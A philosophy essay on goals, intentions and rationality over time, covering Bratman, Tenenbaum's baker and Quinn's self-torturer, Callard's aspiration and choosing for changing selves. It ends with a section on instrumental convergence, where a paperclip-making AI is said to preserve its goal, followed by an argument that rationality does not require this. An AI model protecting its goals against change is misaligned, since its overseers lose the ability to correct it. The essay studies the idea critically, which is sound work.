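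The problem of the rock returns with goals, because we could describe the rock as trying to roll downhill or even as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues add a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could say that this is its goal and that it always succeeds. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a principle, such as a preference for simple or useful goals. We also have to decide what counts as adaptation. A policy that goes right in cell 2 and left in cell 4 adapts in one sense, because its output changes with its input, but it is also a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input.

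They conclude that agency is relative to a frame and describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Their argument is informal, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

The examples support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Speed is also relative to a frame, but physicists don't regard it as a matter of taste, because they can use a measurement made in one frame to calculate what an observer in another would measure. Some frames are also better than others for a given question. For example, we should include a blind man's stick when we ask whether he can cross a room. Once we have drawn a boundary and named a goal, the rest is often a matter of fact. Whether the walker would set off for cell 5 again after a push, for instance, doesn't depend on our choices.

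### Usefulness and striving

A high score might show that something is striving, or only that an observer finds it useful to talk about a goal. The score is less subjective than the second reading suggests, because it compares a prediction from the goal with an even guess, rather than with the best prediction a particular person could make. A physicist who could calculate the walker's every movement would get the same score as anyone else. If two observers use the same options and candidate goals but get different scores, they have seen different behaviour or at least one has made a mistake.

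It can also pick out course correction, which striving requires. In the example, the goal of being in cell 3 scores only if the agent's steps depend on where it starts. The robot that always rolls right scores nothing for cell 3 because it doesn't correct its course when it starts on the wrong side. We can look for more such corrections by pushing the agent about before each decision.

But a marble in a bowl rolls right if we release it to the left of the lowest point, and left if we release it to the right. Relative to the goal of being at the bottom, it scores 1 bit, the same as the walker who always steps into cell 3. We could refuse to count rolling as an action because the marble does nothing for the sake of returning. That is a good reason, but it relies on a judgement about what the marble is doing, which we had to make before calculating the score.

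The measure also misses some people who are striving. The patient with a damaged cerebellum tries hard to bring the glass to his mouth, but his hand swings from side to side. If it moved towards his mouth only half the time, he would score 0 for the goal of drinking. A beginner who cannot yet hit the right piano keys might do no better. Both make corrections of the wrong size, but they still make them in order to drink or to play.

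So predictive gain is evidence of striving, and fairly strong evidence when it survives many kinds of interference, but something can have predictive gain without striving, or strive without it. Grace's parked cars are an even harder case. While both cars stand in their driveways, they behave identically, and any candidate goal gives them the same score. Yet one couple are already doing what they want, while the other two each have a trip in mind that they haven't started.

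## Plans, unfinished actions and vague ends

The couple in Grace's second parked car each want a trip, but they have no plan. If they decided on the sea, they would look for their towels and stop arguing about the mountain, even if one of them still liked the mountain better. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people who settle a matter this way have an *intention*, and that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. If he is right, a ranking and a set of beliefs leave out something that people rely on when they pursue an end over time.

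### Settling the matter

A commuter doesn't mind whether she walks to work by the river or over the hill, so she ranks the two routes equally. Once she decides on the hill, she stops comparing them and puts a letter in her bag to post in the postbox at the top. She can do this without coming to prefer the hill.

Ferrero (2022) explains in *Agency and time* that, on Bratman's view, intentions are commitments that settle what someone will do later. They belong to larger plans, which are partial, so the commuter can choose the hill now and work out later when to leave. Intentions are also fairly stable. If she reconsidered her choice at every corner, she could not arrange to meet a friend at the postbox.

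She could have a tied ranking and believe that she will take the hill without intending to take it. On a day when she means to go by the river, for example, she might predict that she will absent-mindedly turn up the hill out of habit. Her intention therefore can't be reduced to the ranking plus the belief.

A decision theorist can reply that deciding changes the outcomes. Once the commuter has arranged to meet her friend, taking the river means letting him down, so the routes are no longer tied. This explains much persistence, but perhaps not all. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, 2023) reports four experiments in which people moved towards one of two equally desirable destinations in simple navigation games. Unlike those of a purely desire-driven agent, their movements showed signs of commitment, including persistence with a goal.

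The two kinds of agent can differ when the walker starts in the middle of a row of seven cells, with equally good cafés in cells 1 and 7. She decides on cell 7 and steps right, but a gust blows her back to cell 3. Cell 1 is now two steps away and cell 7 is four, so a maximiser who likes to arrive sooner would go to cell 1 instead. If the walker continues to cell 7, she is following her decision rather than her ranking. This wastes two steps, although a general habit of sticking to decisions may still save her time and trouble.

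### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried in 1990 to make this kind of commitment precise by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of their definition. An agent x has p as a *persistent goal*, for a reason q, if:

- x believes that p is false;
- x wants p to be true at some point;
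- x goes on wanting this until she believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

In symbols, where ¬ means "not", ◇ means "at some point from now on" and □ means "always from now on", the definition is

BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p)].

Suppose a baker wants there to be a cake because guests are coming. She keeps the goal until she believes that the cake is ready, that she will never make one, or that the guests have cancelled. If we leave out q, she keeps the goal even if she believes the guests have cancelled. Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe such an agent as "fanatically committed" in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*.

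The first two clauses of the definition require a gap, since the baker must believe there is no cake now and want one later. This suits a cake but not the swimmer beside her rock, who is already where she wants to be. The last clause adds a duration, since it concerns the baker's future beliefs and goals as well as her present ones. Suppose two bakers believe and want exactly the same things at noon, but at one o'clock one of them loses interest for no reason. By this definition, only the other baker had a persistent goal at noon. It would be more natural to say that both were committed and one gave up. But the definition does capture the idea that we couldn't find commitment by looking at someone's mind at a single moment.

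In Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent *intends* an action if she has a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that she was doing it. Doing it by accident would not achieve that goal. Rao and Georgeff point out that Cohen and Levesque still build intentions out of beliefs and goals, but use whole sequences of them.

The definition doesn't say when the baker has to start. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a household robot called Bobby. After an update that stops him dropping tasks too quickly, Bobby puts off shopping for dinner until just before the store closes at five. An open bridge delays him, and he comes home with nothing. Another update lets him schedule tasks but not reschedule them, so when three hours of cleaning overlap with his two o'clock shopping trip, there is again no dinner. In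 the paper's own model, an intention is an action paired with a time, and the agent can revise it when it no longer fits the agent's other intentions and beliefs.

### The cake and the radio

Bratman adds intentions to beliefs and desires. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks that we should start from actions instead of momentary states of mind. *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023), a summary of his book, sets out this "extended theory of rationality". When someone reasons "I am making a cake, so I am making the batter", the premise and the conclusion both describe something she is doing that takes time. The theory's two main requirements are that an agent must take sufficient means to the ends she is pursuing, and that she must give up or change ends she cannot achieve together.

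Tenenbaum describes decision theory as deriving a momentary choice from momentary preferences. "Momentary" describes when someone has the preference, not what it is about. At noon the baker can prefer one whole afternoon to another, so Tenenbaum's objection applies to rankings of histories as well as to rankings of states.

He also objects that such rankings are too definite. Is a life in which he reads 3,182 novels and barely does his job better than one in which he reads 3,181 and works slightly harder? He may have no answer, and he doesn't think rationality requires one. Most of our ends are vague in this way. Someone who starts writing a book has not decided how good or how long it has to be, or when she must finish it. This objection applies to rankings settled in advance, whether or not they mention the present.

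In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum describes someone who bakes a cake with interruptions. He turns on the oven, does something else, whips the eggs, stops to listen to the radio for a minute because his mixer drowns it out, and measures the flour. Tenenbaum calls the baking a "gappy" action because listening to the radio is not a means to making the cake. But baking still limits what he may do in the gaps. If a friend asks for help moving house, he has to say he can't because he is baking.

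He also can't listen to the radio forever, because eventually the eggs will collapse or he will have to leave for work. But one more millisecond surely won't ruin the cake, and he is enjoying the programme. So at each moment he prefers to listen a millisecond longer, and if he always acts on this preference, he never bakes the cake.

### An argument about moments and afternoons

Tenenbaum concludes that a person's rationality over a period does not *supervene* on her rationality at each moment in it. In other words, two people could be equally rational at every moment of an afternoon although only one of them was rational over the afternoon as a whole. We can reconstruct his argument for this *nonsupervenience thesis* as follows:

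1. A baker has the end of baking a cake this afternoon and knows how to do it.
2. At every moment, she prefers to listen to the radio for one more moment, because that moment will not make the difference between an acceptable cake and none.
3. She is therefore not irrational at any moment for listening a moment longer.
4. If she listens on at every moment, she never bakes the cake.
5. Someone who has an end and knows how to achieve it, but through her own choices never takes sufficient means, is irrational over the period.
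6. So a baker who always listens on is irrational over the afternoon, but not at any moment in it.
7. A baker who listens for a while and gets up in good time is not irrational at any moment or over the afternoon.
8. So rationality over a period does not supervene on rationality at each moment.

Premise 7 already conflicts with the rule that an agent should always do what she most prefers, because the successful baker gets up when she would rather listen. Tenenbaum accepts this. In his view, rationality must permit people to act against their preferences for the sake of a vague end. It must also require them to use this permission often enough, though not on any particular occasion.

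The philosopher Erasmus Mayr objects that a requirement with no time attached may seem too weak to guide anyone. In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) replies with the case of a nervous skydiver at the open door of a plane. She may take a moment to collect herself, but if she waits too long, the crew will close the door. She has to jump soon enough, but no sensible theory would specify the instant at which she must bend her knees.

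A decision theorist could instead reject premise 2. Suppose the baker values a cake as much as 100 minutes of radio, and the moment when it becomes too late to bake is equally likely to be any point between the 40th and 60th minute. After 40 minutes, another minute of radio carries a 1/20 chance of losing the cake. The expected loss is worth 100/20 = 5 minutes of radio and the gain is only 1, so she should get up. Dividing the time into milliseconds does not change this, because the gain and the risk shrink in the same proportion. A tiny risk is worth taking only if the benefit is large enough, and a millisecond of radio is too small a benefit.

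This reply works well if there is a deadline that the baker doesn't know. Tenenbaum sometimes allows for this, but his main claim is that many vague ends have no exact deadline to be uncertain about. He supports this claim with a case in which the agent seems to know everything relevant.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn introduced the case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. If he turns it up every week, after about nineteen years he will have $10 million and be in such agony that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

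Each week he seems to have a good reason to continue, because he gets $10,000 for a change that he cannot feel. But if he prefers each setting to the one before, and also prefers 0 to 1,000, no utility function fits his preferences. It would have to satisfy

u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(1,000) < u(0),

which is impossible, because it makes u(0) less than itself.

A decision theorist will say that one of his preferences must be mistaken. If he would pay more than $10 million to undo all thousand steps, then the average step adds pain that is worse for him than losing $10,000. So at least one step must add pain that outweighs what he is paid for it. Suppose, for example, that the pain at setting s is as bad for him as losing 20s² dollars.

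| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 250 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 251 | $2,510,000 | $1,260,020 | $1,249,980 |
| 500 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $20,000,000 | −$10,000,000 |

On these figures he should stop at 250. The next step would bring him another $10,000, but the extra pain would cost him $10,020.

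Tenenbaum objects that this gives the wrong advice about single choices. Suppose a bad back already causes someone as much pain as setting 250. A company offers her $10,000 to test a cosmetic product that will raise her pain to the level of setting 251, which she can't tell apart from 250. If the added pain is as bad for her as it is for the self-torturer, then by this reasoning she should turn the money down. Tenenbaum thinks it would be rational to take it and renovate her kitchen. He bases this judgement on a principle he calls *nonsegmentation*, which says that a solution to the puzzle must let people accept such an offer when it comes only once.

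At setting 250 this is not a serious problem for the decision theorist, because taking the money would be a mistake of only $20. But if her back already hurt as much as setting 600, the same unfelt change would cost her $24,020, and accepting $10,000 for it would be a large mistake. That is hard to believe of a change she can't feel. But the self-torturer can't feel any of the thousand changes that take him from comfort to agony either. If none of them harms him significantly, the harms do not add up to the harm of the agony.

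Tenenbaum accepts that they need not add up. In his view, the series of choices affects the man's end of living a relatively pain-free life, so he may refuse the money at some point. The single offer to the woman with the bad back does not threaten that end, so she has no such reason to refuse.

### Choosing a plan

The self-torturer could choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then stick to it, which is roughly what Quinn recommended. Ranking whole courses of action would not be enough, because the courses open to him are the 1,001 stopping points, and he ranks those in a circle. He needs a plan that still binds him when he would rather go one setting higher.

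Ferrero describes two views of such a week. On *straightforward maximisation*, people should abandon a plan whenever their current ranking favours something else. On *constrained maximisation*, they should choose the best option that fits their plan, even if their current ranking favours one that does not. Someone who takes the constrained view can reject premise 3. If the baker planned to get up at four o'clock, it would be irrational for her to go on listening then.

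Tenenbaum replies that a baker did nothing irrational if she planned to get up at four, got up at two minutes past and made a good cake. He denies any separate requirement not to reconsider. He also thinks we can do without future intentions as a special kind of mental state. In his view, forming an intention to paint a fence is just an early stage of painting it, like painting the first inch, except that the gap in the activity comes at the beginning.

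Tenenbaum thinks people need policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. Someone with perfect "practical judgment" would write often enough without any policy, but the rest of us put things off. This can happen without hyperbolic discounting. The man who never plays his piano might value every future day equally and still find, each evening, that one more evening without practice will make no difference. A stricter policy would help him, but strict policies can also make people inflexible. Tenenbaum mentions people who can't enjoy a sunny day in March because they had planned to work, much like Bobby after his last update.

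Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, finds this account of practical judgment unsatisfying because it describes a pattern of behaviour without explaining what produces it. People who allow themselves occasional exceptions often make too many. She suggests that the best way to avoid changing plans too often might be to accept a rule against changing them at all, even though the rule is stricter than necessary. This is a plausible account of why intentions resist reconsideration, and it does not make each lapse irrational in itself. But it does not refute premise 3, since a useful rule can forbid a harmless moment of listening to the radio.

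Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, discusses another of Tenenbaum's examples. Larry is choosing between becoming a professional footballer and staying at home with his children, and he cannot rank one above the other. He spends $200 on a ball and net, changes his mind ten minutes later, and now needs a $200 DVD about being a stay-at-home father. Tenenbaum says Larry is not irrational unless he changes his mind so often that he no longer has enough money. Andreou thinks something has gone wrong well before then, for example if his changes of mind take him from a good financial position to a merely satisfactory one, when he could have had either life without wasting the money.

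### Gaps in the ranking

Perhaps the baker's preferences are incomplete. There are many reasonable ways to make "too late to bake" precise, and we might say she prefers one afternoon to another only if it is better on all of them. Suppose the last moment to start could reasonably be any whole minute from 40 to 60, and a cake is again worth 100 minutes of radio.

Stopping after 40 minutes is then better than stopping after 39, because she hears another minute of radio and still gets the cake on every reasonable deadline. But she has no preference between stopping after 50 minutes and stopping after 51. If the deadline is 50, she loses the cake by listening for the extra minute, while on any other deadline the extra minute makes no difference to whether she gets it. So premise 2 is false, because she does not always prefer to go on listening.

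This doesn't solve the problem. Between minutes 40 and 60 she has no preference either way, so she may go on, and she never prefers getting up to listening for one more minute. She can therefore keep listening until minute 61 without ever choosing something she likes less than the immediate alternative. By then every reasonable deadline for the cake has passed, and she has 61 minutes of radio and no cake when she could have had 40 minutes and a cake.

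The argument therefore still works if Premise 2 is replaced by the weaker claim that she never prefers to stop. To avoid the loss, she needs something besides her incomplete preferences, such as a plan, or a rule against ending up with anything worse than an option she has already passed up. Tenenbaum objects more generally that theories that allow gaps in preferences still start from the wrong attitudes.

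### Good enough

If the self-torturer can't choose the best setting, he has to choose an acceptable one. Tenenbaum calls this *satisficing*, which means settling for enough of each of one's ends. People usually recommend satisficing because we have limited time and brainpower. Tenenbaum thinks even a perfectly rational agent would have to do it, since for every setting there is another one that the self-torturer prefers.

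Andreou objects that "good enough" may set the standard too low. Suppose the self-torturer would find it satisfactory to stop at setting 0 and great to stop at setting 20. Stopping at 0 would be irrational, even though 20 is not the best setting either. She proposes that when there is no best option, a rational agent should choose one squarely within the highest category available, such as "great". An agent can do this even when their preferences go in a circle, because the settings can still go from satisfactory to great to terrible.

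Tenenbaum accepts such categories for a single end. A meal can be superb or merely pretty good, and pain can be slight or severe. But he doubts that we can always apply them to a combination of ends, such as an amount of money together with an amount of pain. He doesn't think that the strength of a person's desires matters to this kind of rationality, so he can't use it to explain why one combination would be great for her and another merely satisfactory. He prefers to say that people revise their ends until they fit together, for example by aiming for a significant amount of money with only a little pain. He admits that the two proposals may differ mainly in wording.

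Andreou's proposal seems closer to how people choose. Someone comparing two jobs often finds one great overall, without first deciding how much salary and how much free time would be enough.

### One moment at a time

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends *time-slice rationality*, the idea that what is rational for someone to do at a time depends only on her state of mind at that time. On this view, there is no further question about whether she was rational over the afternoon, so premise 5 is false. The baker without a cake has had a disappointing afternoon, but any mistakes she made were at particular moments.

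Suppose a hundred people each take one more fish from a lake, and the fish die out. We can regret the result without supposing that the people form a single agent who was irrational. If the baker at three o'clock and the baker at four o'clock are related in a similar way, the cake can be lost without anyone having been irrational. Ferrero reports that Andreou, in her work on agency and time, asks why, if we think of a person as a series of momentary agents, the present one should defer to the values of an earlier one.

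In *Rational Powers in Action II*, Tenenbaum replies that the attitudes we need to assess are not momentary. If he was writing a book from 2010 to 2020, whether he pursued this end rationally depends on what he did over the whole ten years. He contrasts this view with *diachronic* theories, such as Bratman's, which still assess an agent at a particular moment but allow her past attitudes and actions to affect the assessment.

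The comparison with the lake also has a weakness. The people at the lake may not know what the others will do, and each can gain at the others' expense. The baker is the only person involved, she knows what she is doing, and she ends the afternoon with less of what she wanted all along. It is natural to criticise her, and Hedden can allow the criticism as long as it applies to particular moments. For instance, if she could see at three o'clock that she was likely to go on listening, she may have been irrational not to set an alarm.

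### Trying, and not starting

Tenenbaum's theory is clearest when people know how to achieve their ends, as the baker does in premise 1. Paul points out that people often don't. Nobody knows a sure way to have a successful career or to avoid chronic pain, yet a relatively pain-free life is the end that is supposed to let the self-torturer stop.

Tenenbaum answers that uncertainty changes what people are doing. During the pandemic he set out to travel to Rio de Janeiro, but realised that he did not know whether he could get there and back on the dates he had free. From then on, he says, he could no longer be travelling to Rio, but he could be *trying* to travel there. Trying has its own standards, one of which is that someone who is trying to do something will, other things being equal, choose the means more likely to work.

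Paul replies that people who try to do something judge themselves by whether they succeed. A runner who stays at a party all night before a marathon can still try to finish the race the next day. A rational runner nevertheless turns down the party, because it is incompatible with finishing. This is a good objection to a sharp line between doing and trying. Tenenbaum can answer that the runner who goes to the party is not doing her best, but Paul's point is that a rational runner stays home because she wants to finish, not because she wants to do her best.

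Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, considers people who have not yet acted. Suppose someone has decided to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that he has to register. The registration page is about to close, but he doesn't intend to register. He already seems irrational. But he has taken no steps towards the race, so a theory that starts from actions appears to have nothing to assess.

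Tenenbaum could describe the swim as a gappy action that starts with a gap. But if Brunero never does anything towards the race, there are no active parts for the gap to precede. He compares such a gap to the hole in a doughnut that somebody has eaten. He proposes that the theory start from future intentions as well as actions.

Tenenbaum replies that the swimmer may have done more than Brunero supposes. If he has turned down a party because of the race, he is already pursuing it. If he really has done nothing, his irrationality may lie in his beliefs, since he seems to believe both that he will swim and that he won't do what swimming requires. But this doesn't fully explain what is wrong with him, because he could make his beliefs consistent by no longer believing that he will swim, and he would still have failed to do something easy that he knew his plan required. Brunero's remedy requires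 little change to the theory and brings it closer to Bratman's. It also leaves the argument about the baker unchanged, because she has already turned on the oven.

### "She is baking"

Andreou's main objection is to step 6. She can accept premise 3, that listening a moment longer is never irrational in itself, but she denies that the baker must therefore be free of irrationality at every moment. She distinguishes what someone completes in a moment from what she is doing at that moment. A woman who turns on the oven at two o'clock is baking a cake at that moment, although nobody can complete a cake in an instant. Similarly, someone who is supposed to be writing a book may read one more web page, which is harmless in itself, and at the same moment be frittering away her life. If frittering away her life is incompatible with her end, she is irrational at that moment.

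Tenenbaum answers that someone can be frittering away her life only if she ends up having frittered it away. He thinks killing works the same way, since nobody can be killing someone who does not die. Crossing a street is different, because a pedestrian can be crossing even if she never reaches the other side. On his view, if the would-be author reforms and writes her book, she was never frittering away her life, so she was not yet doing anything irrational in her early idle days.

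Ordinary usage is less clear than this. We can say that a man was drinking himself to death until he met his wife, although he is still alive. If so, it can also be true that the author was frittering away her life until she reformed. Andreou says that the nonsupervenience thesis still seems right to her. But if the author who fails is irrational at some moments, the thesis reduces mainly to a claim about explanation: she is irrational at those moments because of the longer activity they belong to, not the other way round.

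Both philosophers draw on Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008). Thompson emphasises that "she is baking a cake" can be true even if the kitchen burns down soon after she turns on the oven and no cake ever results. Linguists call this the *imperfective paradox*. The paradox does not arise for activities that Aristotle regarded as complete at every moment, such as seeing, because someone who is seeing a thing has already seen it.

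Can we say what she is doing in terms of completed histories? Levesque and colleagues count an action as happening now if the present falls between its beginning and its end. This works if the woman finishes her cake. But in the history with the fire she never finishes baking it, so by this definition she was not baking a cake before the fire and only believed that she was.

In the 1970s the linguist David Dowty proposed looking at other histories as well. Roughly, she is baking a cake if she ends up with one in every history that matches the actual one until now and then continues normally. This deals with the fire, because kitchens do not normally burn down. But suppose a pedestrian is halfway across a road and doesn't see a lorry that is about to hit her. If things continue normally, she never reaches the other side, even though she is crossing the road now. We could ignore the lorry when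 we select the histories, but we would be doing so because it interferes with her crossing, which is what we were trying to define.

The selection also depends on what people are aiming at. Imagine two cooks who have each turned on an oven and cracked four eggs into a bowl when a fire alarm sends them out of the building for good. One was making a cake and the other a soufflé, but their movements were the same, so we can't tell from a record of those movements which cook was making which dish. If we add each cook's intention to the description of every state, a ranking of histories can treat the interrupted cake differently from the interrupted soufflé. But then our description of the histories already includes what each cook was doing, so the histories don't explain it.

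A vague end makes it even harder to choose the histories. When the baker turns on the oven, she may not have decided between lemon and chocolate, or how late would be too late. If so, she is already baking without aiming at any exact set of completed afternoons.

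## Ends that change while they are pursued

A baker can choose between lemon and chocolate while the oven heats up, which makes her end more definite. People also swap one end for another partway through, and some spend years working toward an end they don't yet have. This last group is the hardest to represent with a ranking settled in advance, because the ranking would have to give weight now to something they will only care about later.

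### Learning more and wanting something else

Suppose the walker is going to cell 5 to catch a bus when someone tells her that it leaves from cell 1 today, so she turns round. Her ranking of the cells has reversed, but she still ranks the histories in which she catches the bus above the others. Her end has stayed the same, and she has only learned more about how to reach it.

Suppose a young man saves for ten years to open an animal sanctuary. By the time he has the money, he no longer cares much about animals, and he buys a boat. His end has changed, although he has not discovered anything new about animals or boats.

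In an expected utility calculation, the walker's news changes the probabilities, while the man's change of heart changes the utilities. We can often tell these changes apart by asking what the person would have said beforehand. The walker would have agreed that she should go to cell 1 if the bus left from there, but the man, at twenty, would not have agreed that he should buy a boat if he stopped caring about animals.

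The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we can usually explain behaviour without supposing that tastes change. In one of their examples, a person's desire to enjoy music stays the same, but she gets more enjoyment from each hour of listening as she gains experience. Suppose that an hour of listening is worth one tenth of the number of hours she has already listened, and an hour of chess is always worth 3. If she has 50 hours to fill, listening is worth 122.5 in total and chess 150, so she should play chess. If she has 100 hours, listening is worth 495 and chess 300, so she should listen to music, even though the early hours are dull.

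This account explains many acquired tastes well, but it works less well for the man with the boat. A sanctuary may now satisfy him less than it once would have, but at twenty he wanted the animals' safety, not his own satisfaction.

### Callard's music student

The philosopher Agnes Callard studies people who set out to change what they value. In one of her examples, a student takes a music class to learn to love classical music. *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Callard's book of the same name, describes someone who has to work to stay awake in such a class. A classmate who only wants a good grade may sit through the same recordings, but he would happily take the grade without them.

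Callard calls the student's activity *aspiration*. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she argues that we cannot make sense of it using familiar kinds of reasons. The student knows that her appreciation of music is defective and feels the need to improve it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) explains that one side of the student's reason appeals to her as she is now, while only the person she will become can fully see the other.

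The case against explaining her effort with a ranking runs roughly as follows:

1. The student's effort is rational, and she makes it for the sake of music itself, not just for a grade.
2. If a ranking of hers explains this effort, it is either her present ranking or her later one.
3. Her present ranking gives little weight to music itself. It could explain why she wants the grade, but then she would stop working once the grade was safe.
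4. Her later ranking gives music a lot of weight, but she does not have that ranking yet, so it cannot be what gets her to class.
5. So neither ranking explains her effort.

Callard supports this with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's love of music follows from something she already valued, such as impressing her friends, she has only worked out the consequences of her old values. If it has no rational connection to her old values, it has come to her by luck, and she has not brought it about herself.

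Callard responds by denying that the earlier self must set the standard for the later one. A student who finds a fugue repetitive in October can suspect that she is missing something, and take as her standard the ear for music she hopes to have in June. Curiosity and a good teacher may be what get her to class, so the future does not have to act on the present. But whether she is succeeding there depends on a standard she does not yet fully grasp.

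This describes the student well, but later approval cannot by itself give a future self authority. If she fell in with gamblers instead, she might be glad in June that she had learned to love roulette. Callard describes aspiration as learning in the domain of value, which assumes that there is something in music to learn about. Someone who doubts this will think that only the student's taste has changed.

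*Aspiration* also has critics who think the student is less detached from music than Callard suggests. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of the book, objects that Callard's agents have no desire for their pursuits, only intellectual respect. Most people who sign up for a music class presumably enjoy some music already. This weakens step 3, though slight enjoyment would more naturally lead someone to play a favourite record than to study a difficult quartet for a month.

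### Wanting to become a music lover

A defender of rankings can say that the student already has the relevant end. She wants to love music, though she does not love it now. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to such higher-order desires with the example of an addict who wants his drug but wishes he didn't.

Callard denies that approving of a value could amount to acquiring it. The student can at most conclude from her present values that she *ought* to love music. Similarly, a feminist may conclude that her values commit her to a kind of political activism and still feel indifferent to it. This is convincing, but the defender can agree with it, since she claims only that wanting to love music motivates the student to attend class.

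On this version of the reply, the student has an ordinary preference about how her life will go. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the class will lead her to love music. If she values that result at 20 and the tedium of the class at −4, taking the class has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2, so she should take it.

Callard accepts that people often change themselves in this way. Someone may join a gym because she wants to be healthy and expects to come to like exercise. But she knows beforehand what is good about the result, just as a patient knows that she wants a cure even if she leaves the choice of medicine to her doctor. An aspirant cannot be sure until the end that she wants the value she is trying to acquire. Callard contrasts the aspirant with a banker, described by the philosopher Jean Hampton, who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and finally left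 Wall Street for clown school. He had to resist his family's expectations, but he had very little to learn about what he wanted.

Callard also asks where the student's preference came from. If it came from an earlier value, we can ask the same question about that value, and eventually we reach a child too young to have created any values. This is a good argument against the idea that people derive all their values from older ones. But it is a weak objection to decision theory, which does not try to explain where preferences come from.

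The student's uncertainty doesn't settle the question either, since the calculation already includes a chance of failure. What she values at 20 is harder to state exactly. Suppose a pill would make her love any sound with violins in it. If she only wanted to be someone who loves music, she could take the pill and skip the class. She would probably refuse it, because it would not help her hear what is good in a quartet. She wants to appreciate whatever good listeners hear.

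She can have this end in September, just as the walker can want to reach the bus stop without knowing where it is. The student's end could stay at the top of a ranking all year. To that extent, she is learning about a fixed end, and step 3 of the argument is false.

But the walker will recognise the bus when she sees it, while the student cannot yet tell a good performance from a dull one. Her ranking barely helps her choose which recording to study next or judge whether she is making progress. In November she may realise that she has been following the tunes and ignoring how the parts fit together. She then corrects her standard of success as well as her approach. By June she has many detailed preferences about music that nobody could have inferred from her ranking in September, so a ranking fixed in advance represents her end only in outline.

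It would also be a mistake to concentrate on the day she enrols. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, another review of Callard's book, that people who decide to become parents imagine parenthood and spend time with other people's children, and that the moment when they say "let's go for it" is part of a longer change.

### Choosing for two selves

Even if nobody could write down the student's later preferences in September, she has to decide whether to enrol. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about how to make such decisions. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, each with their own utilities. She should combine these into a weighted average,

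U = a·u(past) + b·u(present) + c·u(future),

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1, and choose the option with the highest expected value of U.

In a simple example, the past gets no weight and the student knows how each option would change her. The music class meets on the same evening as a chess club. She will come to love music if she takes the class, but her values will stay as they are if she joins the club.

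| Option | Utility now | Utility for the music lover she may become | Utility for the chess player she may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music class | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Chess club | 6 | 3 | 6 |

We judge each option by her present self and by the later self it would produce. If the later self has weight c and the present self has weight 1 − c, the music class scores 2(1 − c) + 9c = 2 + 7c, while the chess club scores 6 whatever c is. The class is better if c exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights the class scores 5.5, so she should play chess. If c is 0.6, it scores 6.2, so she should study music.

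The table does not determine whether c should be 0.5 or 0.6. The student in September would welcome any weight that led to chess, and the music lover any weight that led to music. Averaging their opinions about the weight would require further weights. Asking which option she will later be glad of does not help, because she will be glad of whichever she chooses. The music lover prefers the class by 9 to 3, and the chess player prefers the club by 6 to 2.

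The utilities also need a common scale. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, we can halve the music lover's utilities to 4.5 and 1.5 without changing any of her preferences. With c at 0.6, the class would then score 3.5, less than the club. Pettigrew recognises that his proposal requires comparisons between selves, and he defends them.

Other considerations, such as how long each self will last, might support particular weights. The music lover may live for fifty years, while the student will have her September values for only a few months. Selves who resemble the present one might deserve more weight, but this would count against the kind of change an aspirant wants. A past self who made sacrifices might deserve some weight too, although few people think a woman should become a ballerina because she longed to be one when she was six. These are partly ethical questions about what people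 owe to their other selves, and knowing the utilities does not settle them.

It also matters whether the weights belong to particular selves or to "now" and "later". If the student gives 0.4 to her September self and 0.6 to her June self, her combined ranking can stay the same all year. If she instead gives 0.4 to whoever she is now, the ranking may change as she does, much as discounting from the present can lead someone to abandon a plan.

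### The timing problem

An agent can lose an end as well as gain one, and many writers on AI assume that a rational agent would try to avoid losing its ends. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the usual reasoning, using an imagined machine whose goal is to produce paperclips. If the machine considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will normally keep the goal it has. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so goal preservation appears on lists of means that agents with very different ends would all use. The claim that such means exist is called the *instrumental convergence thesis*.

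Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals in this way. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies on means-rationality, so their argument concerns only that:

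1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the ends it has.
2. While the agent still has an end, it has not yet failed to achieve it by dropping it.
3. After the agent has dropped the end, failing to achieve it is not a failure to achieve an end that the agent has.
4. So there is no time at which dropping an end makes the agent fail an end it has.
5. So means-rationality does not require the agent to keep the end.

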